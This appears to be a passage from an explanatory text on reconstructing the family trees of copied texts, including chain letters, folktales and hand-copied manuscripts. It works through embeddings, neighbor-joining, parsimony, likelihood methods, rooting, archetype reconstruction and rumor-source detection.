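Almost none of the wording survives, but an investigator can still compare the claims. "Half a dozen" matches the "six" in C and D, though the match is uncertain because people also say "half a dozen" when they mean five or so. "Anna" and the three hundred dollars were in the original, so they don't help to place the retelling, and the surname is gone. To code a rumor this way, the investigator decides in advance which claims to record, such as who did something, where, when and for how much, and then fills in the same list for every version.

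Folklorists use lists like this for stories. In *The Phylogeny of Little Red Riding Hood* (2013), the anthropologist Jamshid Tehrani compared 58 tales from 33 populations, all in English translation. He wanted to know whether "Little Red Riding Hood" and "The Wolf and the Kids", in which a wolf tricks young goats into opening the door, were separate traditions. Tales from Africa and East Asia have elements of both. In many African versions the victim is a girl, as in "Little Red Riding Hood", but an ogre attacks her in her own home, as the wolf does in "The Wolf and the Kids".

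Tehrani coded 72 features of the plot, including whether the hero was one child or a group of siblings, whether the villain was a wolf, an ogre or a tiger, which tricks the villain used, and whether the victim escaped, was rescued or was eaten. Three methods of analysis produced the same main groups, but with varying support. One measure of support is how often a group reappears when the tree is rebuilt many times from random selections of the features. Another is the share of sampled trees that contain the group, when trees with a higher probability under a model of how features change are sampled more often.

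| Group | Support when features were resampled | Support under the model of change |
|---|---|---|
| Little Red Riding Hood | 62% | 87% |
| The Wolf and the Kids | 49% | 55% |
| East Asian tales | 35% | 64% |

Nearly all the African tales belonged with "The Wolf and the Kids". The exception was an Ibo tale from Nigeria, which grouped with European versions of "Little Red Riding Hood". Its collector had already thought it was a retelling of the European story, so the grouping matched independent evidence.

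Tehrani suggested that the East Asian tales came from a mixture of the "Little Red Riding Hood" and "The Wolf and the Kids" traditions. When he removed them, support for separating the two traditions rose from 62% to 83% on the resampling measure and from 87% to 98% under the model. Mixed tales would weaken that support because they share features with both traditions.

Morrison objected in *The phylogenetics of Little Red Riding Hood* (2013) that Tehrani's main diagrams had no root, so they couldn't show which tales came first. He tried four ways of adding one, and three made the East Asian tales the earliest branch, which fits a rival theory that they preserve features of a common ancestor. Tehrani replied that his paper did include a rooted analysis. He had placed the East Asian tales as a separate early branch, and had still found that the ancestor of the other two traditions probably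 lacked five of the episodes they share with the East Asian tales, including the victim's excuse for going outside. The choice of root affects the explanation of the East Asian tales but not the division into three groups.

The tales may also be unrelated. A critic quoted in Open Graves, Open Minds' *Origins of the Fairy Tale* argues that people often invent similar stories independently, and that such studies assume the connection they need to prove. For this reason, a shared plot about a dangerous animal that eats a child is weak evidence of copying, while one about a villain who asks to come in, fails a test of his hand and then disguises his voice is much stronger evidence.

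Coding can also count one difference several times. A Cinderella story with no slipper can't have a glass slipper or a satin one, so recording all three as absent counts one absence three times. Sakamoto Martini, Kendal and Tehrani (2023), in *Cinderella's Family Tree*, note that earlier studies, including Tehrani's own, treated such features as independent. For 266 Cinderella tales, they defined 74 slots in the plot, such as the object that identifies the heroine, and 237 features that could fill or describe those slots. They recorded a feature as absent only when the tale could have had it, and as missing information when the rest of the plot ruled it out.

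In tests on stories that people had passed along experimental chains, this coding recovered the known histories very accurately, and better than the more usual coding did. The tree for the real Cinderella tales was much less clear because tellers had often mixed traditions, and a branching tree can't fit repeatedly combined stories, even with better coding.

The investigator also has to decide when two different details are versions of the same thing. In many French oral versions of "Little Red Riding Hood", the girl unknowingly eats her grandmother's flesh and drinks her blood. Charles Perrault's 1697 version has no such meal, but the grandmother gives the girl a red hood. Vaz da Silva (2016), in *Charles Perrault and the Evolution of "Little Red Riding Hood"*, argues that the hood replaced the meal, because in both something red passes from the old woman to the young one.

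If he is right, listing the meal and the hood as separate features misses a connection. But a coder willing to make such interpretations could connect almost any two stories. One safeguard is to write the coding rules before building the tree and have a second person apply them without knowing which tales are supposed to be related.

### Comparing meanings

Software can compare retellings without a list of features by using *embeddings*, the lists of numbers that Jiang and colleagues used to compare the meanings of models' answers. Texts with similar meanings should get similar lists, even if they share few words. The usual comparison, cosine similarity, multiplies the two lists number by number, adds the results and divides by the product of the lists' lengths, where a list's length is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers.

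Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the calculation. The lists (3, 4) and (4, 3) each have length 5, so their similarity is (3 × 4 + 4 × 3) / (5 × 5), or 0.96. *Embedding distance* is 1 minus the similarity, in this case 0.04.

This makes embeddings useful for finding copies that a search for shared words would miss. The retelling about Anna should be close to all four letters and far from a recipe or parking notice. But it may be about equally close to all four, because they mean nearly the same thing and the differences that reveal its ancestry, such as "five" or "six", change the meaning only slightly.

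In the luck letters, too, the change from "six days" to "51 days" marks a whole line of descent but makes little difference to the story. Changing "life" to "wife" alters it much more. Embedding distance weights a change by its effect on meaning, not by how unlikely two copyists are to make it independently.

Even for judging general similarity, other methods sometimes work better than embeddings. *Text Distance from Nested and Hierarchic* (2026) reports that three methods based on repeated pieces of text outperformed both gzip compression and BERT, a neural network often used for embeddings, when training data was scarce or the texts were of an unfamiliar kind. These results don't show whether the methods can reconstruct descent, which also requires separating inherited changes from other similarities.

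When AI agents have reworded an instruction, an investigator can use embeddings to find possible copies and match up their passages. The investigator can then list the details in each passage, such as the address for the passwords, the deadline, the reason given and any odd phrase like "the overnight desk". Two versions with the same wrong deadline may be closely related, even if their embeddings are no more alike than those of any other pair.

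## Building the tree and checking it against known histories

Distance methods build a family tree from the table of distances by joining copies that are close together. Feature methods use the list of features to compare many possible trees and keep the one that best explains the copies' readings. All of these methods give the same tree for the four invented letters, but they often give different trees for real texts.

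### Joining neighbors

The simplest distance method, UPGMA, joins the two closest copies, treats them as a single copy using their average distance from each of the others, and repeats. Teemu Roos, in another chapter of the *Handbook of Stemmatology*, explains that UPGMA is reliable only if every line of descent changes at the same rate, which hardly ever happens with texts.

*Neighbor-joining*, which Saitou and Nei introduced in 1987, corrects for uneven rates by considering how far each copy is from all the others. It calculates a score for every pair:

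```
score(i, j) = (n - 2) × d(i, j) - r(i) - r(j)
```

Here *n* is the number of copies, *d*(*i*, *j*) is the distance between copies *i* and *j*, and *r*(*i*) is the sum of the distances from copy *i* to all the others. The program joins the pair with the lowest score.

Every row of the distance table for the four letters adds up to 10. A and B are two edits apart, so their score is 2 × 2 − 10 − 10, or −16. C and D also score −16. The other four pairs are four edits apart and score 2 × 4 − 10 − 10, or −12. The program can start with either pair that scores −16, so suppose it joins A and B.

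It then adds a point X for their ancestor and works out how far each of them is from it:

```
length of A's branch = d(A, B)/2 + (r(A) - r(B)) / (2(n - 2))
                     = 2/2 + 0
                     = 1
```

B's branch also has length 1. The distance from X to C is (*d*(A, C) + *d*(B, C) − *d*(A, B))/2 = (4 + 4 − 2)/2 = 3. D is also 3 from X. The only way to connect the three remaining points, X, C and D, is through a second new point, Y.

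```
   A               C
    \ 1         1 /
     X ---- 2 --- Y
    / 1         1 \
   B               D
```

The path from A to C has length 1 + 2 + 1, which matches the four edits in the table. X is the lost "Anne" copy and Y is the lost "six" copy. The two changes on the branch between them, in the first name and the number of friends, separate the pairs. The diagram has no root, because distances alone can't show where on the tree the original belongs.

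The correction for uneven rates matters in the earlier case where five further changes in C left D closer to A and B than to C. UPGMA would join D to A and B, but neighbor-joining still finds the right tree. C's row now adds up to 25 and the other rows to 15, so A–B and C–D each score −26 and every other pair scores −22. The program assigns all five extra changes to C's branch, which grows from 1 to 6.

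### Counting changes

*Parsimony* means choosing the tree that requires the fewest changes. The tree that pairs A with B requires six, one for each feature in the list.

Now suppose the tree paired A with C and B with D. The program counts the changes in each feature by working inward from the tips. A has "five" and C has "six", so at least one change happened between them, and their ancestor could have had either word. The same is true of B and D. The two ancestors could have had the same word, so no third change is needed. "Anne" and "Anna" also require two changes on this tree, and the other four features still require one each, so the total is eight. Pairing A with D also requires eight changes.

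Four of the features don't affect which tree is chosen. "Millar", for example, occurs only in A, so it requires one change wherever A is on the tree. Only readings that divide the copies into groups of at least two affect the choice. This resembles the textual scholar's rule about shared errors, but nobody has to tell the program which reading is the error. "Anne" in two copies and "Anna" in the other two divide the copies in the same way whichever came first.

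Four copies can form only three unrooted trees, so a program can check them all. Ten copies can form about two million, and twenty about 200 billion billion. Counting the changes on one tree is quick, but Roos says that finding the best tree with certainty is practical only for up to about a dozen copies. With more copies, programs start with a plausible tree, rearrange its branches and keep any improvement, so they may miss the best one.

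Parsimony can also wrongly group two distant lines of descent that have both changed a great deal. Some of the same changes will have occurred in both lines by coincidence, and under parsimony each one counts as a sign of common ancestry. If typists in two lines of luck letters had each misspelled "Philippines" and "receive", parsimony might group the lines together. Biologists call this error *long-branch attraction*.

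### Adding a model of change

Parsimony normally treats all changes as equally likely, but in the luck letters names and sums of money changed far more often than instructions. *Maximum likelihood* uses an explicit model of how often readings change. For each tree, the program calculates the probability of the readings in the surviving copies, then chooses the tree that makes them most probable.

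Suppose every feature has two possible readings and a 10% chance of changing along any branch. For the first name, the most probable history on the tree that pairs A with B is that X had "Anne", Y had "Anna", and the name changed only between them. The probability of that history is ½ × 0.9⁴ × 0.1, or 0.0328, where ½ is the chance of starting with a particular name. The three other combinations of names at X and Y add 0.0073, for a total of 0.0401. On the tree that pairs A with C, the total is only 0.0081.

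The first name is therefore about five times as probable on the correct tree, and so is the number of friends. The remaining features are equally probable on both trees. Together, the readings are about 25 times as probable if A is paired with B as if A is paired with C or with D.

Bayesian methods also calculate the probability of the tree itself. This requires a *prior*, the probability assigned to each tree before looking at the copies. If all three trees start out equally probable, the correct one ends up with a probability of about 25/(25 + 1 + 1), or 92%.

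That figure depends heavily on the assumed rate of change. At 1% per branch it would be 99.9%, and at 30% it would be only 54%, because coincidences would be common. Programs usually estimate the rate from the copies, but they still depend on which model the investigator chooses.

With more copies, there are too many possible trees to calculate the probability of each. The program MrBayes instead moves from tree to tree, visiting more probable trees more often, and by default stops once it has collected a million. Tehrani used it to calculate the second support figure for each group of "Little Red Riding Hood" tales. Another program, BEAST, can combine the tree with a model of movement between places, which epidemiologists use to trace outbreaks.

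In the same handbook, Manafzadeh and Staedler warn that Bayesian probabilities calculated from real data often seem too high, with most groups close to 100%. An oversimplified model can cause this. Most models treat features as independent, so they would count "wife" and the "her" that goes with it as two separate changes, and evidence that favors a group by a factor of five would be counted as favoring it by a factor of 25.

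Resampling, Tehrani's other measure of support, doesn't need a model of change. For the four letters, a program would repeatedly draw six features at random, allowing repeats, and rebuild the tree after each draw. About 9% of the draws would include neither the first name nor the number of friends, so they would give no reason to prefer any tree. But resampling has the same trouble with linked features, since it also treats "wife" and "her" as separate evidence.

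### Parents and children in one collection

Biologists developed these methods for living species, none of which is the ancestor of another, so the methods put every sample at the tip of a branch. But a collection of letters may include both a letter and copies of it.

Suppose the "Anne" copy is found. It is one edit from A and B and three from C and D, the same distances that neighbor-joining calculated for X. The program would attach it to X by a branch of length zero, and the investigator could recognize it as the text that A and B came from. Real branches seldom have a length of exactly zero. Jean-Baptiste Guillaumin, who reviews the criticisms of digital methods in the handbook, recommends treating a text on a very short branch as a possible ancestor and checking its readings. If it has an odd error that its supposed descendants lack, it probably isn't their ancestor.

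Most of the biological methods also split each branch in two, but a luck letter may have twenty direct copies. These methods represent those copies as a series of two-way splits with very short branches between them, and the order of the splits is arbitrary. Semstem, a method Roos and Yuan Zou proposed in 2011, allows any number of branches at one point and can place a surviving copy inside the tree, according to the University of Helsinki.

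Forensic researchers who trace altered images and documents often assume that no ancestor is missing from the collection. Every text except the first then has its parent in the collection, and the program only has to find it.

One way to find the parent is to use *directed dissimilarities*, which measure how hard it is to turn one text into another, separately in each direction. A full photograph is easy to crop, but nobody can recover it from the cropped version. Omissions in a text can work similarly. Suppose the "six" copy also survives, and that deleting a word counts as 1 while adding one counts as 3. The dissimilarity from the "six" copy to D is 1, because "noon" is deleted, and from D to the "six" copy it is 3, because "noon" is added. The "six" copy is therefore more likely to be the parent.

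The program looks for the set of links with the lowest total weight in which every text but one has a single parent and no links form a loop. If it chose the lowest-weight parent for each text separately, two very similar texts might each become the other's parent.

The difficulty is setting the costs of insertion and deletion. Marmerola, Oikawa and colleagues (2016), in *On the Reconstruction of Text Phylogeny Trees*, note that people insert adjectives as readily as they remove them, and that the best clues to direction vary from one collection to another. They describe a measure for computer programs that gives deletion a higher cost than insertion, because it is harder to remove a keyword without changing what the program does. For the letters, insertion had the higher cost.

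Marmerola and colleagues therefore dealt with direction separately. Their software first builds a *minimum spanning tree*. It repeatedly adds the shortest remaining link between two texts, skipping any link that would close a loop, until all the texts are connected. It then picks one text as the root and points every link away from it.

This can be misleading when the real parents are lost. With only the four original letters, the software would link A to B and C to D, then join the pairs with one of the four remaining links. One letter in each pair would become the other's parent. But A has "Millar" and B has "3000", and neither has the other's change, so they are more likely to be two copies of a lost letter. When Marmerola and colleagues tried their method on a set of hand-copied texts, it similarly made one text the parent of three others, although all four descended from a copy that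 wasn't in the collection.

### Copies with more than one parent

Someone who receives two letters may combine them. Suppose a fifth letter, G, takes its first sentence from C and its second from A:

> Send this to six friends by Monday noon. Anne Millar did and won 300 dollars.

G is two edits from A, two from C, and four each from B and D. Neighbor-joining still pairs A with B and C with D, and attaches G to the branch between the pairs. Anyone who looked for the original in the middle of the tree would wrongly pick G, which is newer than both A and C.

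Guillaumin built a neighbor-joining tree from a 245-word passage in medieval manuscripts of the Latin author Martianus Capella. The mixed copies, which drew on more than one source, gathered near the center of the tree, but the readings indicated that the common ancestor belonged elsewhere. A mixed copy can also pull its two parents closer together in the tree, so it may distort how unmixed copies appear to be related.

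The conflict is easier to see in the individual readings. The five letters have every combination of two days and two surnames:

| | Miller | Millar |
|---|---|---|
| Friday | B, D | A |
| Monday | C | G |

If "Monday" and "Millar" each arose once and nobody mixed copies, at least one of the four possible combinations (neither change, only "Monday", only "Millar", or both) would be missing. Two changes on separate branches would never appear together. If one change happened in a descendant of the other, every letter with the later change would also have the earlier one. But G has both changes, A has only one of them, and C has only the other, so one of the assumptions is wrong.

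Philipp Roelli and Dieter Bachmann built a method on this test. It checks each reading against all the others and gives more weight to those that cause few conflicts. It then uses the weighted differences as distances to build a tree.

Longer stretches of agreement are better evidence that G is a mixture than the table alone, which can't settle the question because a copyist working from C could have written "Millar" independently. G matches C throughout the first sentence and A throughout the second, so a tree built from the first sentence would put G beside C, and a tree built from the second would put it beside A. Guillaumin notes that an investigator who divides a text this way has to guess where the copyist changed sources, and that a copyist who consulted two copies throughout may leave no clear boundary. The luck letter L28 is a harder case, because the main evidence of mixing is two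 old readings in an otherwise newer text.

An investigator can still use a tree when only a few copies are mixed. They can remove those copies, as Tehrani did with the East Asian tales, build a tree from the rest, and then add each one back with two parents. If removing a few copies doesn't resolve the conflicts, a network is a better choice, because a tree would leave out many of them.

NeighborNet, the most common network method, starts from the same distances as neighbor-joining and draws a box wherever two groupings conflict. In Guillaumin's small invented example, the boxes correctly connected a mixed copy to both of its sources. The network for Martianus Capella was so tangled that it served mainly as a warning about the relationships near the center. A box can also appear when copyists independently make the same change, so it doesn't prove that anyone mixed two copies.

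Another program, PhyloDAG, identifies which copies have two parents. Roos says it works reliably only for up to 20 or 30 surviving copies. It also assumes that a copyist chooses between the parents separately for each reading, whereas the writer of G took a whole sentence from each.

Editors of the Greek New Testament use their own method because its manuscripts contain so much mixing. One manuscript, Codex Sinaiticus, has about 23,000 corrections in some 800 pages, and each could have brought in a reading from another copy. Wherever the manuscripts differ, the editors decide which reading probably gave rise to which, and a computer adds up these decisions. The result depends on the editors' judgment at thousands of places, but the method allows a text to have several ancestors instead of forcing the manuscripts into a tree.

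### Tests on texts copied by hand

Nobody knows the true history of most old texts, so scholars first checked computer-generated trees against their own. According to *Phylomemetics*, Robinson and O'Hara applied parsimony to the Old Norse narrative *Svipdagsmal* in the early 1990s. The result agreed very well with a conventional family tree based partly on the scribes' records of their copying. Those records make the agreement more persuasive, because two trees based only on the same readings could share the same mistakes.

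A stricter test is to create a new set of copies and record who copied what. Matthew Spencer and colleagues (2004) had volunteers copy by hand the opening of the German poem *Parzival* in English translation. A contest for reconstructing copying histories used 16 of these copies (University of Helsinki, *Example*).

The contest's main test was harder. Its organizers and 17 volunteers used pencil and paper to copy "The Death-Psalm of Bishop Henry", a text of about 1,200 words in old Finnish. This is the incomplete set of copies on which the compression program CompLearn did badly. A few of the copies had more than one source.

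The contest used the same score as Merivuori and Roos, based on three copies at a time. A tree gets half a point when only one of the two histories, the true or the reconstructed one, has a tie. Pairing A with C in the four letters would score 33%, and a random tree of a larger collection scores about 50%. The University of Helsinki published these results, which include a third set of copies with a known history:

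| Method | *Parzival* | "Death-Psalm" | Third set |
|---|---|---|---|
| RHM | 79.9% | 76.0% | 76.9% |
| Parsimony | 77.8% | 74.4% | 74.5% |
| Neighbor-joining | 81.5% | 64.4% | 76.2% |
| NeighborNet | 77.8% | 59.1% | 70.2% |
| CompLearn | 81.5% | 52.7% | 70.6% |

RHM is named after Roos, Heikkilä and Myllymäki, who developed it and also worked on the "Death-Psalm" experiment. Like parsimony, it searches for the tree with the least change, but it measures change by compressing segments of about ten words. A small change in spelling therefore counts for less than a new word, and a change in word order has little effect.

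On *Parzival*, the five methods score within four points of each other, a difference too small to rank them from one small set of copies. On the "Death-Psalm", parsimony and RHM score at least ten points higher than the others. Roos and Heikkilä concluded that these two methods seem to do better on large, complicated collections, though Roos says more comparisons are needed. The missing copies, gaps and mixing all make the "Death-Psalm" harder to reconstruct, but the scores don't show how much each contributed.

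A method that did well on one set could also do badly on another. ParsimonySplits, which isn't in the table, had the highest score of all on *Parzival*, 83.7%, but scored only 56.8% on the "Death-Psalm". Someone who tested it only on *Parzival* would have trusted it far too much.

The contest also included a real manuscript tradition whose history nobody knows. A specialist in the text found neither of the two submitted trees plausible and useful, although the contestants' methods had scored 79% and 82% on *Parzival*.

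Finding the direction of copying is a separate problem from finding which copies are related. Researchers at the University of Helsinki also scored neighbor-joining on whether it showed which of two "Death-Psalm" copies was closer to the root. With three unusual copies left out, it scored 68% for relationships and 58% for direction. Neighbor-joining doesn't try to find direction, so the 58% is mostly chance.

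For *Copystree*, a study by Pompei, Loreto and Tria (2018), students in Rome played a game that gave them three minutes to retype a text of about 85 words. The software hid more and more of each text behind spots or gaps, as if it were an aging manuscript. The game produced 24 known histories, which the researchers tried to reconstruct with neighbor-joining and two similar distance methods.

The researchers took every possible set of four copies and tested whether the tree paired them correctly, as in the example of A, B, C and D. The methods got 10% to 19% of these sets wrong on average, compared with about half for random trees. The researchers also counted the inner branches that contradicted the true history, and found that 30% to 51% were wrong, compared with 74% to 85% for random trees. They concluded that the trees were broadly right but had many individual copies in the wrong place.

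The students made two kinds of change that cause particular trouble for a distance method. Students in separate lines of descent sometimes filled a gap with the same new word, which made their copies look related. Others corrected an earlier typing error, which removed the evidence that they had copied from a text containing it. Because of such corrections, the distance from the original grew more slowly than the number of copying steps. Luck letters would have the same problem, since anyone who can spell "receive" can correct a misspelling of it.

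### Tests on edited and rewritten texts

Marmerola and colleagues tested their spanning-tree method on a much larger scale. They used software to generate 15,000 family trees, each with 10 to 50 texts, from news articles of 350 to 700 words. To make a copy, the software replaced words with synonyms, added or corrected misspellings, and inserted or removed adjectives, adverbs and sentences.

The method measured the distance between texts with *tf-idf*, which compares how often words and short phrases occur and gives more weight to the rare ones. It found 94% to 98% of the true parent-child links, even when the edits to each copy amounted to half its length. These scores are much higher than those for hand-copied texts, but the measures differ and the task was easier because no text was missing, no text had two parents, and the software made its changes at random rather than to repair the sense.

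The method chooses as the root the text with the smallest total distance to all the others along the tree, which is a reasonable guess if the original had descendants in every direction. It chose the correct root only about 30% of the time, but its choice was on average about one link from the true root.

Wikipedia articles were a much harder test for this rule. Marmerola and colleagues used 4,289 sequences of revisions from 859 articles. When an editor restored an earlier version, the researchers counted the next revision as a new branch from that version, but most short histories were still a single chain. With edit distance, the method found about 88% of the links. It got fewer than half of them in the right direction and chose the correct root less than 1% of the time, because the text with the smallest total distance is near the middle of a chain and the original is at one end.

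Marmerola and colleagues did better with a program trained on known histories. It learned from examples of originals and later versions which words tended to appear in each. On Wikipedia, the best variant of the program chose the correct root for 46% to 55% of the histories of up to 50 revisions, perhaps partly because first versions tend to be short and cover less.

On the news articles, the trained program was right more than 96% of the time. But people wrote the originals and one piece of software made all the copies, so the program only had to recognize the human's text. That could help when a person writes an instruction and AI agents reword it, but not if an agent wrote the first version too.

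Marmerola and colleagues also tried their method on short answers that 19 people wrote for a study of plagiarism. For each of five topics, some participants had copied from a single Wikipedia article, rewriting it to varying degrees, while others hadn't used it. In the true history, therefore, every copied answer came directly from the article and none came from another answer. The method made the article the root for three topics and placed it next to the root for the other two. However, it also put every uncopied answer in the tree, because it had no way of leaving one out.

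In all these tests, copies were easier to group than to put in order, and this seems likely to hold for other texts whose wording mostly survives. The methods that did best on the "Death-Psalm" need a word-by-word alignment, so freer rewriting is a different problem. Shen, Forstall and colleagues (2018), in *Practical Text Phylogeny for Real-World Settings*, used word embeddings instead. Embeddings were competitive with other ways of representing a text on the synthetic news articles and the Wikipedia histories. They were highly effective on a new collection of fan fiction based on fairy tales, where writers can change the wording freely.

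## Finding the root and the original wording

The family tree of the four invented letters requires six changes wherever the investigator places the root. Moving the root only reverses the direction of some changes. If the root is at X, the lost ancestor of A and B, someone later changed "Anne" to "Anna". If it is at Y, the ancestor of C and D, someone changed "Anna" to "Anne".

| Position of the root | Original readings | Changes on the way to X | Changes on the way to Y |
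|---|---|---|---|
| At X | "five", "Anne" | none | "six", "Anna" |
| At Y | "six", "Anna" | "five", "Anne" | none |
| Between X and Y | "five", "Anna" | "Anne" | "six" |
| Between X and Y | "six", "Anne" | "five" | "Anna" |

The other four changes occur on the branches leading to single letters, so every row adds up to six. The true history has "five" and "Anna", but the differences among the letters give no reason to prefer it. Distances don't help either because, as Roelli points out, they are the same in both directions.

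### Choosing a root

The simplest choice of root is the *midpoint*, halfway along the longest path between any two copies. The longest paths between the four letters are four edits long, and their midpoint is halfway between X and Y. This is the right place, but it doesn't determine the original wording, because "five" with "Anna" and "six" with "Anne" both fit there.

The midpoint is reliable only if every line of descent has changed by about the same amount. If the writer of C again made five further changes, the longest path would be nine edits, and its midpoint would be 4.5 edits from C, on C's own branch. The investigator would wrongly conclude that C split off first and that D is more closely related to A and B than to C. Shortened copies can also mislead. Roelli found that software moved a drastically abridged version of a late Roman medical text toward the center of the tree, where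 an investigator might mistake it for a text close to the original.

Biologists usually root a tree with an *outgroup*, a relative that branched off before all the species they are studying. Roelli's example is a shrew in a tree of primates. Suppose the investigator found an older letter that read "Send this to five friends by Friday noon. Anna Miller did and won a car." It would attach between X and Y, and its "five" and "Anna" would show which readings were original. But a letter that asked for ten copies and named Mary Jones would match neither side.

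Most texts have no outside relative, because their authors create them more or less from nothing. Roelli notes that an early translation can sometimes be used instead. The French, Dutch and German luck letters that Bennett and colleagues set aside might have helped root the English ones, but only if the translators had worked from letters older than the English root.

Dates help if changes accumulate at a steady rate. The investigator tries different positions for the root and looks for the one where a copy's distance from the root rises most evenly with its date. If all four letters date from the same year, each should be equally far from the root, so the root lies halfway between X and Y. If instead the letter picks up one change a year, and C and D are two years newer than A and B, then C and D should be two changes farther from the root, and only X fits as the root. "Anne" would then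 be the original reading, even though the texts are the same.

Real texts seldom change so steadily. Luck letters changed in bursts, when someone retyped a worn photocopy, and deliberate rewriting is even less regular.

Changes that rarely reverse can show the direction of copying without any assumption about rates. A copyist could easily lose "noon", but someone copying D would have little reason to add it, so D is probably not the original. This reasoning doesn't help with "Anna" and "Anne", which are easy to confuse in either direction. "51 days" is a better clue in the luck letters, because a worn "51" is unlikely to look like "six".

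Roelli suggests that software could search for eye-skips and use them to find the direction of copying in parts of a tree. Eye-skips may be rare, though. He compared about 3,000 words from each of several dozen manuscripts of a Latin astrological text and found only a few. An apparent eye-skip can also be misleading. If someone writes an extra phrase above a line, the next copyist may move it into the text and repeat the word it was attached to. The shorter version then looks like the result of an eye-skip, although it is the original.

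### Reconstructing the lost text

Once the root is in place, the investigator can reconstruct each lost ancestor, starting with those closest to the surviving copies. Each ancestor gets the reading that most of its direct descendants have, and a tie stays open until the next step. A and B both have "Anne", so X gets "Anne". They disagree on the surname, so X could have had "Millar" or "Miller". Y has "Miller", which breaks the tie at the root. The same steps restore the day, the hour and the money:

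> Send this to [five or six] friends by Friday noon. [Anna or Anne] Miller did and won 300 dollars.

Only the two readings that separate the pairs are still undecided. Manuscript editors have this difficulty whenever a tree begins with two branches. Roelli says they then rely largely on their own judgment, a weakness that Joseph Bédier criticized in 1928.

A tree can still support a reading other than the most common one. Roelli imagines a passage with four readings in ten manuscripts of the Swedish law code whose tree Schlyter printed. Four manuscripts have one reading, three have another, and only two have the reading that the tree supports. One of those two manuscripts forms a main branch by itself and the other belongs to the opposite branch, so the reading they share probably comes from the root.

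*Lachmannian Archetype Reconstruction for Ancient Manuscript Corpora* (Hoenen, 2015) tested automatic reconstruction on texts whose originals are known. Hoenen used 21 hand-made copies of the *Parzival* passage and 13 of a French text, *Notre Besoin*, each about 1,000 words long. Software built a maximum-likelihood tree for each set. He then reconstructed the originals in two ways, by voting up the tree, as in the example, and by calculating the most probable readings under a model of change. For comparison, he also took the most common reading among all the copies, without a tree, and chose readings at random.

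| Method | *Parzival* | *Notre Besoin* |
|---|---|---|
| Voting up the tree | 88% | 94% |
| Most probable reading under the model | 73% | 90% |
| Most common reading, no tree | 87% | 95% |
| Random choice | 38% | 49% |

These scores cover only the places where the copies disagreed. Over the whole text, voting up the tree restored 96% and 97% of the words.

The tree made almost no difference to the vote. It was also poor, scoring 51% and 55% on the three-copy test, little better than guessing. The reconstruction worked anyway because most volunteers had kept the original word at most places. Most copies are less likely to keep the original word in a collection where one late copy has most of the descendants, as the "It works" letter did.

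Nor can a vote restore a word that none of the copies has, such as "Fabam" in Seneca's satire.

### How long the original reading lasts

Even with a perfect tree, the original reading may be unrecoverable if copyists change it often enough. Elchanan Mossel reviews the mathematics in *Survey: Information flow on trees*. In the simplest case, a feature has two possible readings, such as "Anna" and "Anne". Each copy is copied *b* times, and each time the reading switches to the other one with probability *e*.

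After *n* hops, the probability that a copy has the original reading, including cases where it flipped and flipped back, is:

```
(1 + (1 - 2e)^n) / 2
```

If *e* is 0.1, this falls to about 55% after ten hops, hardly better than a coin toss. But if *b* is 2, there are 1,024 copies by then, and together they may show what no single copy can. On average, copies with the original reading outnumber the rest by (*b*(1 − 2*e*))^*n*. This lead has to compete with random variation, which would be about the square root of the number of copies if they varied independently:

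```
average lead        (b(1 - 2e))^n
---------------- = --------------- = (sqrt(b) × (1 - 2e))^n
random variation      sqrt(b^n)
```

The ratio grows with each hop if *b*(1 − 2*e*)² is greater than 1 and shrinks if it is less than 1. For *b* = 2, the threshold is *e* ≈ 0.146.

| Chance of a flip (*e*) | Average lead after ten hops | Random variation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 110 copies | 32 copies |
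| 0.2 | 6 copies | 32 copies |

Copies with a common ancestor also share its flips, so the true variation is larger. But when *b*(1 − 2*e*)² is above 1, the variation grows no faster than the lead, and some information about the original survives any number of hops. At or below 1, the information fades to nothing as the hops increase, even for someone who knows the whole tree and uses the best possible method. *Exact Phase Transitions for Stochastic Block Models and Reconstruction on Trees* (2022) traces the threshold to work by Kesten and Stigum in 1966.

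Even when information about the original wording survives, an investigator can still get the wording wrong. Suppose *e* is 0.1, *b* is 2, and the investigator has both of the first two copies. There is a 1% chance that both flipped and an 18% chance that they disagree, in which case the investigator has to guess. The answer would therefore be wrong 10% of the time, and thousands of later copies couldn't reduce that.

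The choice of method matters close to the threshold. Mossel notes that taking a simple majority of the copies works right up to the threshold. When *b* is 2, parsimony fails sooner and does no better than guessing once *e* reaches 0.125.

The result assumes that every copy has the same number of successors, that flips are independent and equally likely everywhere, and that neither reading helps the text spread. It also assumes that the investigator sees only the distant copies, so a surviving early copy could still reveal the original reading. "Anna" must be as likely to become "Anne" as the reverse, although *Reconstruction for the Asymmetric Ising Model on Regular Trees* (2017) notes that the threshold remains exact if the two probabilities are roughly equal. With three or more readings, a version of the formula still gives the point at which counting them stops being useful. But Mossel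 gives examples in which the arrangement of the readings on the tree carries information that the counts don't.

For a real text, *b* must count only the copies that people pass on in turn. If everyone who got a luck letter made the required twenty copies, *e* could be as high as 0.388. If the number of letters in circulation held steady, *b* would average 1, and any flipping would eventually erase the original reading. The luck letters' instructions would last much longer than their names and sums of money.

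### Rumors with no surviving wording

An investigator tracing a rumor spread by word of mouth may know who has heard it but not what anyone said. Shah and Zaman (2009), in *Rumors in a Network*, asked whether the investigator could identify the source from the network of acquaintances alone. In their model, one person starts the rumor, and everyone who hears it passes it to each acquaintance after a random delay. The investigator knows who has heard the rumor and who knows whom, but not when anyone heard it.

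Suppose five people have heard a rumor, and lines connect those who know each other:

```
Tom --- Ruth --- Lena --- Max
                   |
                  Ida
```

If Tom started it, Ruth must have heard it next, then Lena, then Max and Ida in either order. That makes two possible orders. If Lena started it, there are twelve. *Rumor centrality* is the number of possible orders for each person, which a formula gives without listing them:

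```
R(v) = n! / (product of the branch sizes)
```

Here *n* is the number of people who have heard the rumor and *v* is the possible source. Each person's branch includes that person and everyone the rumor could reach only through them, so the source's branch contains all *n* people. If Ruth is the source, the branch sizes are 5 for Ruth, 3 for Lena and 1 for each of the others, which gives 120/15, or eight orders.

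| Possible source | Orders | Share of all 28 |
|---|---|---|
| Lena | 12 | 43% |
| Ruth | 8 | 29% |
| Max | 3 | 11% |
| Ida | 3 | 11% |
| Tom | 2 | 7% |

If everyone has the same number of acquaintances, counting those who haven't heard the rumor, all the orders are equally likely. Each person's share is then the probability that they were the source, provided the investigator had no reason to suspect anyone in particular.

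The person with the highest score is the *rumor center*. According to *Contagion Source Detection in Epidemic and Infodemic Outbreaks* (2023), no branch leading away from the rumor center contains more than half of the people who have heard the rumor, and there are at most two such centers. Shah and Zaman proved that on a tree the rumor center is also the person with the smallest total distance to everyone else. Marmerola and colleagues used much the same rule to choose the root of a set of texts.

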